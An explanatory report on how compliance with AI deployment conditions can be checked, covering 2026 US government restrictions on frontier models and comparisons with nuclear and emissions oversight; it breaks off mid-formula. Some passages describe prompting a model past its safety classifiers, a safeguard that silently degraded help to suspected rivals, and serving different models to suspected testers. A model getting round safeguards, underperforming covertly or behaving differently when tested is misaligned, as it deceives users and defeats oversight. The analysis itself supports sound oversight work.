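# Checking compliance with conditions on the deployment of AI models

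## What deployment conditions are and what it means to confirm one

A deployment condition is a requirement that comes with permission to release an AI model. For example, a regulator can let a developer release a model provided that only certain people can use it, or that it will not help with certain tasks. Regulators of nuclear and industrial plants have long written conditions into licences and sent inspectors to check them. AI models are harder to inspect. The large language models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell run in data centres, and customers normally exchange text with them over the internet without ever receiving the model itself. Millions of people can use the same model at once, and the company can change it between one request and the next. Anyone outside the company who wants to know whether it is keeping its conditions has to decide what to check and how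 much checking is enough.

### Four kinds of condition

Most conditions limit who may use a model, whether customers may train it further, what it may do, or how fast it spreads. Developers adopted the examples below on their own initiative in 2026, but a regulator could make any of them a condition of approval.

A user tier is a class of users with a defined level of access. OpenAI has tiers for security work under its Daybreak programme. On its model GPT-6.2 Astra, ordinary customers and the Daybreak Blue tier get the standard safeguards, while organisations in the Daybreak Red tier can turn on a setting that makes the model refuse fewer requests about hacking. Only Red organisations with a further approval can use a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber.

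Fine-tuning access lets a customer train a model further on its own data, which can change what the model will and will not do. OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve version in steps. Since 7 May 2026, organisations new to fine-tuning have been unable to start training jobs. On 2 July, OpenAI extended the block to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will extend it to all remaining customers. OpenAI's notice gives no safety reason. Models that customers have already fine-tuned stay in service until OpenAI retires their base models. A condition worded only as "no fine-tuning" would therefore leave it unclear whether those models count.

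The clearest example of a capability restriction is a pair of Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the release, describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights, the numbers learned in training. Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners. Fable 5 goes to the public with safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block or reroute those they flag as dangerous. The restriction consists of these safeguards, since the weights still contain the restricted abilities. When Anthropic ran a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

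In a staged rollout, access widens in steps, each of which depends on a date or a result. OpenAI used both with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model went first to a limited set of organisations and was to reach paying customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that only a handful of testers received its full hacking abilities, and that OpenAI said it would widen that group once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". An outsider can check a date, but it is much less clear how they would check a calibration for which the company announced no threshold.

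### One request through a served model

The public interacts with a served model, which consists of the weights plus the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), classifiers, routing and account rules. Suppose an engineer at a water utility asks for a program that exploits a flaw in the utility's own pump software. OpenAI describes its account checks in some detail, and Anthropic describes its classifiers. Together, these descriptions give a fair picture of the steps such a request goes through.

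The account check comes first. For the Daybreak tiers, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an intake form, verification of the business through the firm Persona, and an internal review of eligibility. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the controls for a named project, because they are off by default. The request must then use a key from that project and, for GPT-6 Cyber, normally come from an internet address on an approved list. User tiers and staged rollouts also take effect at this check. The check establishes that the request came from an approved project, but not whose question it was. OpenAI forbids customers to resell or pass on access, but a borrowed key is hard to distinguish from one used by its owner.

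The safety classifier comes next, although the steps overlap. At Anthropic, a probe screens all traffic for hacking requests by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text, so the model's weights are already in use at this stage. The probe passes suspicious traffic to a separate language model, and the results from both determine whether the system blocks it.

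If the classifiers fire, a router determines what happens to the request. At Fable 5's release, Anthropic's apps sent it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Programmers using Anthropic's API got a refusal with a reason, unless they had opted into the same fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the reply identifies the model that produced it, and later turns of a conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic does not list each model's default routing in the API.

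The weights then produce an answer, which depends partly on the system prompt. The prompt can have a large effect. Anthropic dealt with most of the new model's lapses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by rewriting the system prompt of its claude.ai app, so the same weights can behave differently in the app and elsewhere. An output filter reads the answer as the weights produce it and can stop it midway, but the customer may already have received part of it.

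Last, the service may keep a log, which for a single model can be held by the developer, the reseller or the customer. Under the policy in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company by default keeps requests to its most capable models, and the answers, for at least 30 days. But many customers reach Fable 5 through a cloud reseller such as Amazon's Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* states that Amazon keeps those requests and answers itself, for up to 30 days, and does not share them with the developer. In June 2026, Bedrock customers had to share this data with Anthropic, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic is also introducing an option for some customers to hold the monitoring data in their own cloud, and in the meantime lets eligible customers use Fable with no retention.

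| Stage | Condition that takes effect | Customer's view | Cloud reseller's view | Developer's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | User tiers, staged rollout | Its own access | The accounts it sells to | Its approvals, but not who is behind a key |
| Classifier and output filter | Capability restriction | A refusal or a cut-off answer | The traffic it carries | Settings and decisions on its own platform |
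| Router | Capability restriction, user tiers | The model name in the reply | The same name | The routing rules |
| Weights and system prompt | Fine-tuning limits | Answers only | Depends on the hosting contract | The files and the training jobs |
| Log | None; it holds the evidence | Its own history | Traffic it retains | Traffic on its own platform |

At every stage, a regulator without special powers can see only what a customer can see, unless the developer agrees to share more. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI told the US government which partners were taking part in a limited preview of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. That list of names did not show that nobody else had access.

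A checker might have any of four levels of access. In an outside test, the checker can only send requests to the service as a customer would. Access to logs also shows the checker other people's traffic and, if the developer records them, the classifiers' decisions. With access to internal systems, the checker can read the routing rules, account records and history of changes. Access to the weights lets the checker compare them directly with a reference copy (a trusted copy of the approved model) and run the model with its safeguards off.

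Whatever the level, the thing being checked keeps changing, so a finding about one version on one platform on one day may not hold for others. At its release on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 had a safeguard that made it less helpful to people who appeared to be building rival frontier models, without telling them. An outside tester could hardly have told this apart from a model that was bad at the task. After an outcry, which the programmer Simon Willison recorded, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible fallback. The system card's list of changes dates the revision to 11 June. Anthropic reported that it had trained a new hacking classifier by the end of the month and that by August it was sending flagged biology requests to a different fallback model. Older versions also stay available after new ones arrive. By November, three versions of Fable were on sale through five platforms each, and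 three versions of Mythos were available to approved partners.

### What there is to confirm

Confirming a condition means determining only whether the developer kept it. Whether the condition reduced the risk and whether anyone can punish a breach are separate questions, though the three are easily confused.

Keeping a condition is different from reducing a risk, as events within days of Fable 5's release showed. Researchers at Amazon prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers, and an order restricting foreigners' access to both Anthropic models followed. If the condition was that classifiers screen every request, the finding was not evidence of a breach, because a classifier can screen a request and still miss something. If the condition was that Fable 5 give no help in finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic had broken it. Neither reading of the condition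 establishes how much danger there was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, which is relevant to the risk, but Anthropic has an interest in that result.

Confirming whether a developer met a condition is also separate from punishing it for a breach. After the GPT-5.6 preview ended, a White House official denied that OpenAI had needed any clearance to release the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By that account, the government had nothing to penalise, but whether OpenAI had kept to its list of partners was still a factual question.

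How hard a condition is to confirm depends heavily on what kind of claim it is. "These weights are serving" describes a state. A checker with a reference copy of the weights and enough access can test it, but the result applies only to the machines tested and the time of the test. "Under 1% of accounts have access" requires counting both the accounts with access and the total number of accounts. The checker also needs completeness, meaning assurance that the records cover all the traffic and not only a compliant part of it, which is difficult to establish when several companies hold the logs.

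Negative claims such as "No customer can fine-tune the model" are the hardest to confirm, because no number of compliant cases rules out a counterexample. Anyone with an OpenAI account can try to start a training job and watch it fail, but that test would not reveal a private arrangement with a large customer. To confirm the claim, a checker would have to list every way a customer could fine-tune the model and show that each is blocked. Many conditions that sound positive become negative claims when spelled out. For example, "only vetted security teams may use this" means that nobody else does, including a contractor with a borrowed key.

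### How many requests a checker needs

The rarer a breach is, the more requests a checker must sample to find one. Suppose a share p of all requests involves a breach, and a checker examines n requests at random. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one breach, this must fall to 0.05, so n must be ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, that is about 3/p, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The checker therefore needs about 3,000 requests if one in a thousand involves a breach, and about 3 million if one in a million does.

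The same formula also gives an upper limit on the breach rate when a sample contains no breaches. A checker who draws 3,000 requests and finds no breaches can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in a thousand. On a service that handles a hundred million requests a day, that still allows up to about a hundred thousand breaches a day, so sampling can't show that there were none.

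Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the sample is random and that the checker recognises every breach. Someone with the complete logs can draw a random sample of what users did, but an outside tester has only the requests they thought to send. If the checker recognises only a share r of breaches, the number needed rises to 3/(pr), so a checker who recognises half of them must examine twice as many requests. Anthropic says it keeps logs because some misuse can be detected only across many requests, and in its ExploitBench runs the safeguards fired after 27 turns on average. For breaches of that sort, r could be very small for a single request.

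Finally, the checker's requests must be handled the same way as everyone else's. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that a company secretly serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises could recognise likely test questions and send only those to the advertised model. A checker could then send 3 million requests and learn nothing about which model answers other users.

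People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Some would put inspectors and auditors inside the company, where the routing rules and account records are. Others would rather test the public service from outside, because that is what users get and the test needs little cooperation from the company. A more technical group wants the company to prove which model is running, through cryptography or signed statements from the chips, so that less depends on the company's word. Sceptics think that outsiders cannot confirm most conditions by any of these means and that regulators should rely on other tools. These groups disagree mainly about whether anyone can check limits on who uses a model or limits on what it does.

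## The conditions the US government set on AI models in 2026

From June 2026, US officials restricted or reviewed several of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. They did this through an executive order, letters from the Commerce Department and requests to individual companies. The public record is fairly detailed about who could have each model, but contains very little about how officials planned to check that the companies complied.

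### A voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who would get it early. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, puts the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release.

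Under section 3(c) of the order, none of this can be read as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The order therefore set no binding condition on deployment, and a developer could skip the review without violating it. The safeguards it calls for, such as confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, apply to the government's access to the models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the scheme could miss a dangerous model: major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or the review could be too short. Outsiders would have trouble noticing the first two because the threshold is classified, so they could not tell whether a model released without review should have been reviewed.

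### The ban on foreign users

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern behind it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent it.

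The directive was an "is-informed" letter, in which the department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence for something it could previously supply without one. It applied to users and staff inside the United States because export law can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even when that person is in the country.

The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

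The shutdown made the condition much easier to check. While Americans were still using Fable 5, an outsider could hardly have confirmed that no foreign national could use it. Once Anthropic had withdrawn the model from everyone, any customer could send a request and see that it failed. That test could not show whether Anthropic's foreign employees had lost internal access. In its account of the letter, Anthropic mentions no records or audit that it had to supply as proof.

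The ban was clear but highly disruptive. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The ban also disrupted the government's own work. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reported that the NSA had been using the latest version of Mythos and lost access too.

The two sides also disagreed about the reason for the ban. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The administration said that Amazon had raised concerns about the safeguards and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that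 the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), S&P Global (2026) reported.

### A list, then a set of promises

On 26 June, in a letter seen by Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the ban on Mythos 5 with a list of cleared organisations. The letter removed the licence requirement for the organisations named in its annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Nextgov reported that around 100 organisations were cleared.

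A list of organisations is far easier to apply than a ban by nationality. Anthropic could open accounts only for the organisations in the annex, without checking each user's nationality. But a checker would still have to establish who was using those accounts. The passage that Axios quoted covers employees but does not mention contractors, so a foreign contractor working at a cleared bank might still have needed a licence. Lutnick also reserved the right to alter the annex "at any time", so anyone auditing access later would need the version in force on each day. Axios did not publish the first version.

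Lutnick also wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risk of the model reaching people who were not supposed to have it, and was satisfied with the safeguards. Axios could not find out how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. The letter recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, but gave no details.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reported that its new hacking classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's post doesn't include CAISI's results or the number of attempts behind the 99% figure. CAISI had been sharing information about models' capabilities with the public,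 but in June the White House issued a directive that Gizmodo said defanged the unit.

Anthropic published four commitments alongside the news:

- It will give the government early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, together with their safeguards.
- It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse.
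- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a shared voluntary standard for testing and security.

These commitments are much looser than a ban or a list. The government would know whether it had received a model early, but it would have more trouble knowing whether Anthropic had reported every significant jailbreak, because it might not hear about the ones Anthropic left out. Anthropic's post doesn't define "significant", set a deadline for "quickly", or specify any consequences if the company fell short. It is also unclear from the public record whether the department made these commitments a formal condition of lifting the controls or only took them into account.

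### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

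Accounts of what OpenAI had agreed to differ. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners, around 20 companies. Quartz reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer".

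If OpenAI only had to inform the government of its partners, it could add one by sending another name, but if each partner needed approval, adding one before officials answered would have been a breach. Some access to the model was to run through Amazon's Bedrock platform, so Amazon would have held part of the evidence of who was using it. None of these accounts describes anyone checking actual use against the list of partners.

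OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers and people defending computer systems. It accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wide release. Besides the government's request, OpenAI cited uncertainty about GPT-5.6's abilities as a reason to release it in phases, although it judged that the model fell short of "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its own safety framework.

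During the 13-day preview, CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", a phrase the White House disputed. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Altman said that day that the company had made "many changes" during its discussions with officials, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). If any of those changes became a condition of release, nobody outside the talks can check whether OpenAI has kept to it.

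### Who chooses the partners

A week later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration was taking over decisions about who gets early access to new models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions through their own programmes. One source said that a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle puts the White House in charge of approving companies for access. Gold Eagle's stated purpose is to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The White House again denied that it approves releases. An official told CNBC that any testing was voluntary and that companies decided the timing and scope of their releases.

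Both descriptions could be accurate if the administration approved the early partners and left the general release to the company. The order's "trusted partner" provision describes roughly that arrangement, although it calls for the government and developers to choose the partners together. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that even in September it was hard to find out who qualified. Without knowing the criteria or the names, an outsider cannot tell whether a company using an unreleased model is supposed to have it.

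### The unpublished framework

The White House announced at the start of August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. On 4 August officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it and that only participating companies would get the details. The public knows about its contents from people who attended or received briefings.

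According to an account in Axios, the framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, requires storage in high-security environments, and calls for detailed logs of who has used it. These are the only record-keeping requirements in the published accounts of the episode. Logs from the review could show whether somebody had copied or misused a model before release, but they wouldn't help with checking deployment because they would contain nothing about the customers who used the model afterwards.

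The same sources told Axios that officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close to their public form as possible. This makes the review more relevant to what users get, but a company can still change the system prompt, classifiers or routing on the day of release. Axios did not mention any later comparison between the reviewed model and the deployed one.

The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the exemption. Whether the framework covers a closed model depends on "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but Axios's sources said that it defines neither clearly. The framework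 also divides the review among several officials instead of assigning it to one office, so it is unclear who would be responsible for noticing a breach.

### Later models

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case after the summer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company slowed the model's release to add safety tests and rated it as its first model at the Critical level for hacking. Astra also went through the government's voluntary review, which Altman called a "productive process" in an interview with Lutnick the day before the release on 3 September, as reported in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Going by its public statements, OpenAI itself chose the limits on Astra's hacking features that followed, but it is unclear whether officials asked for any of them.

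OpenAI pulled its next model, GPT-6.1, in late September over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). It released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It is unclear whether the government reviewed GPT-6.2 or the autumn versions of Fable and Mythos before release, or set any conditions on them. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic questions about the framework that remained unsettled, including which models it covers, who has seen it and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments.

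### Whether this amounts to licensing

Officials defend their approach largely on legal grounds. The executive order creates no licensing power, taking part in reviews is voluntary, and the action against Anthropic used export controls, a separate authority that the Commerce Department already had. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, do not require sign-off from other departments. He added that the government makes independent assessments of frontier models, and rejected the idea that more regulation means more national security. A White House official defended the secrecy by arguing that officials need not "broadcast" something merely because it is unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

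There is also a practical case for setting conditions by letter, which can take effect the same day. The order gave agencies 60 days to build a process, and two powerful models arrived before the time was up. Altman, whose company had just been through the process, said that government testing was good so long as it was "understandable, fair and quick".

Critics call the result a "de facto" licensing system. As early as 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had set up involuntary preapproval in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar argument from the political left. It argues that no single step created a licence, but that no developer could treat a government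 request as optional after the government had forced Anthropic's models off the market. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that secret rules let a president favour allies, for instance by naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other's.

Others object on narrower grounds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" to regulate such a technology with rules that are both secret and voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A legal critique in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit system that no statute authorised. In September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*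 (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework, since officials left most open-source developers out of the preview.

Kessler's testimony partly supports the critics. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's path. That is hard to reconcile with a review that companies are free to skip. A company weighing such a request would have to take the remark into account, though it does not prove that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 out of fear, and OpenAI gave a different reason.

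Whether a condition is published matters more for checking compliance than whether it is legally binding. Outsiders can test a voluntary commitment if it is published and precise enough, but they can do little with a binding order they cannot read. The table lists the main conditions and reviews of 2026. "None known" means that the published accounts describe no check, although officials may have carried one out privately.

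| Condition or review | Who could observe a breach | Public evidence of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review of up to 30 days (2 June) | The developer and the reviewing officials; skipping it breaks no rule | Altman's remarks on GPT-6 Astra; no published findings |
| No foreign national may use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (12 June) | Any customer, once Anthropic had shut off public access; only Anthropic for use by its staff | The shutdown was visible; no check of staff access known |
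| Mythos 5 only for listed organisations and their employees (26 June) | Anthropic for unlisted accounts; the organisations for who used theirs | None known |
| Anthropic's commitments when Fable 5 returned (30 June) | The government for early access; Anthropic for unreported jailbreaks | Anthropic's summary of CAISI's tests, which covers the safeguards only |
| GPT-5.6 only for about 20 partners (26 June to 9 July) | OpenAI, and Amazon for customers on Bedrock | None known |
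| Access logs, secure storage and limits on staff access during review (August) | Whoever holds the logs | None known; the framework is unpublished |

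## How licence conditions are checked at nuclear and industrial plants

US officials published almost no checks for the conditions they set on AI models in 2026. Nuclear power stations operate under much more detailed rules. A reactor's licence lists tests that the operator must run, and government inspectors work at the site. At coal-fired power stations, instruments in the chimney measure pollution every hour, and gaps in the record cost the operator money. Both systems have run for decades, so researchers and investigators have learned a good deal about how such checks fail.

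### Limits in a reactor's licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors in the United States. Every operating licence includes technical specifications, a set of limits and tests that bind the operator. These specifications come from the plant's safety analysis report, which sets out calculations of how the plant would behave in an accident. If that analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, for example, the NRC makes that the limit in the licence.

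Under the federal rule, eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications*, the specifications include:

- Safety limits, which cap critical quantities such as pressure. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and cannot restart until the NRC agrees.
- Safety system settings, which fix the point at which automatic equipment steps in, early enough to keep the reactor within its safety limits.
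- Limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum equipment that must work. If some of it fails, the operator must shut down or take a remedy that the licence allows.
- Surveillance requirements, which are scheduled tests, calibrations and inspections to show that the plant is within its limits.

A typical nuclear plant licence requires two working emergency diesel generators, so that the plant can cool its reactor if the grid fails. The operator starts each generator about once a month and records the result. If one fails, the operator typically has three days to repair it before it must begin shutting down the reactor. An inspector can check these conditions by watching a generator start, reading the log and counting the days a repair took, whereas it would be hard to check directly that the plant can survive a power cut.

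The operator must also report its own problems. Under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.72, it must tell the NRC within an hour if it declares an emergency, within four hours if it starts a shutdown that the specifications require, and within eight hours if it finds that one of the main barriers against a radioactive release has seriously degraded. For many of these events it must also send a written report within 60 days. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed updating the rules on reporting non-emergency events and cutting routine reports and record-keeping.

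### Which changes need permission

A plant's operator makes many changes over the decades, and the NRC could not review them all in advance. The rule in eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* is a form of change control: it determines which alterations the operator may make without asking, and what it must record. The operator needs a licence amendment if a change would alter the technical specifications. It also needs one if the change would do any of the following:

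- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident that the safety analysis covers
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in important equipment
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material
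- depart from the calculation methods behind the safety analysis

Suppose an operator wants to replace a cooling pump with a newer model. If the new pump delivers the flow assumed in the safety analysis and is no more likely to fail, the operator can install it and record why no licence amendment was needed. But if the new pump runs on software that the backup pumps share, one bug could stop all of them at once. If the safety analysis does not cover that result, the operator has to apply to the NRC before installing the pump.

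The operator must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, the operator sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the reasoning behind it. The NRC therefore learns about most changes after the operator has made them, and relies on the operator to judge what counts as "minimal".

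That judgement can go badly wrong. Southern California Edison concluded under this rule that it did not need prior approval for the design of the new steam generators it installed at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. In January 2012 a tube in one of the generators leaked after less than a year of use. Inspectors found that vibration had worn down many other tubes, and Edison permanently closed the plant in 2013. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had missed a chance to question Edison's reasoning when it inspected the project in 2009.

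The NRC now wants to give operators more freedom. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let them use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let them change some calculation methods without review if they adopt an acceptable programme for verifying their models. The public could comment until 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major one the NRC had finalised under the same executive order.

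### Resident inspectors and escalating oversight

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating power reactor site. They walk through the plant, watch tests and read the operator's records of problems. Specialists from the regional offices join them for larger inspections. The NRC normally limits residents to seven years at one site to keep them from growing too close to the people they inspect.

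Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used the Reactor Oversight Process, which combines inspectors' findings with the plant's own statistics. Operators report performance indicators every quarter, including the number of unplanned rapid shutdowns, or scrams, per 7,000 hours of operation. Up to three is rated green, more than three white, more than six yellow and more than 25 red. Inspectors' findings are rated with the same colours, according to how much the problem adds to the plant's risk. Where the NRC can calculate the effect, a finding is green if the problem adds less than one in a million to the yearly chance of core damage, and red if it adds more than one in ten thousand.

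These colours determine what the NRC does next. A plant with only green results gets the baseline inspections that every plant receives. A white result brings an extra inspection of what caused the problem and whether the operator has fixed it. A yellow one brings a broader inspection, and a red one, or several yellow ones, can bring a large team that examines the whole organisation. In the most serious cases, the NRC can order the plant to shut down. Anyone can roughly predict how the NRC will respond to a given result. This was one purpose of the system, because critics had found the previous one inconsistent and subjective.

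### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The NRC has reduced these inspections considerably. From July 2025, it told inspectors to examine the minimum number of items each procedure allows, instead of an average number. In February 2026, the NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* proposed larger cuts. The table gives the hours of direct inspection per site per year. The last column includes the 2025 reductions and a separate plan for security inspections.

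| Area of inspection | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem-solving and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The commissioners approved the plan on 25 March with changes, set out in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). The staff had wanted to drop the regular team inspection of how operators find and fix their own problems. The commissioners kept it, but only every three years, with a smaller team and a narrower scope. They also scheduled a 175-hour engineering inspection for every three years instead of every year, as the staff had wanted. That averages about 58 hours a year, against 280 under the old programme. In its announcement the next day, the NRC (2026) still put the total reduction at 38%. The commissioners'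 changes appear to make it slightly larger. The engineering decision removes about 117 hours a year from the staff's plan, while the restored inspection adds only about 35, based on the figure in Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*.

The staff's main argument was that plants have become safer. The yearly number of events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over the 25 years to 2024, and there have been roughly half as many scrams a year since 2020 as in the first five years of the system. These figures are fairly strong evidence, because an operator can hardly hide a scram. The number of minor findings is weaker evidence, because it depends on how hard inspectors look. Findings by NRC inspectors reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered.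 The staff recognised that other factors had influenced the number of findings and gave it less weight.

The staff also warned that without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss some hidden problems and take longer to notice early signs of decline. But the staff had some evidence that large teams were not finding the worst problems. Of 972 findings in ten years under the problem-solving procedure, 12 were white, and none of those came from the team inspection held every two years. Resident inspectors and other routine inspections were more likely to catch serious problems.

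Under another change, inspectors will generally document a low-risk finding only if it had some actual impact, such as a scram (a rapid reactor shutdown) or a safety system that could not have worked. If a plant loses some of its safety margin but the equipment still works, the finding counts as minor and stays out of the public report. The operator must still fix the problem, as NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* emphasises, but outsiders will have fewer early warnings. One objection from within the agency, which the NRC has not published, concerned this threshold.

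The NRC is also handing some checks to the operators. By 2028, it will stop leading mock attacks on plants and will observe while operators run the drills, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). It expects its security inspections to need about half as many resources as before. It will also verify the indicators that plants report about themselves during other inspections instead of through a separate procedure, because inspectors rarely found violations. The commissioners asked for a review of the reforms' combined effects and told the staff that they could increase inspections again if safety declined significantly.

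### Measuring a power station's emissions every hour

When a condition concerns a single number, a regulator can require a plant to measure it continuously. Under the US Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, a power station must hold one allowance for every ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needs to know the tonnage to enforce this, so its monitoring rules (40 CFR Part 75) require most coal-fired units to measure the gas continuously.

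One instrument in the chimney measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide, and another measures how much gas is flowing past. Each must take a reading at least every 15 minutes, and a computer averages them for the hour. The mass emitted in that hour is

E = 1.66 × 10⁻⁷ × C × Q

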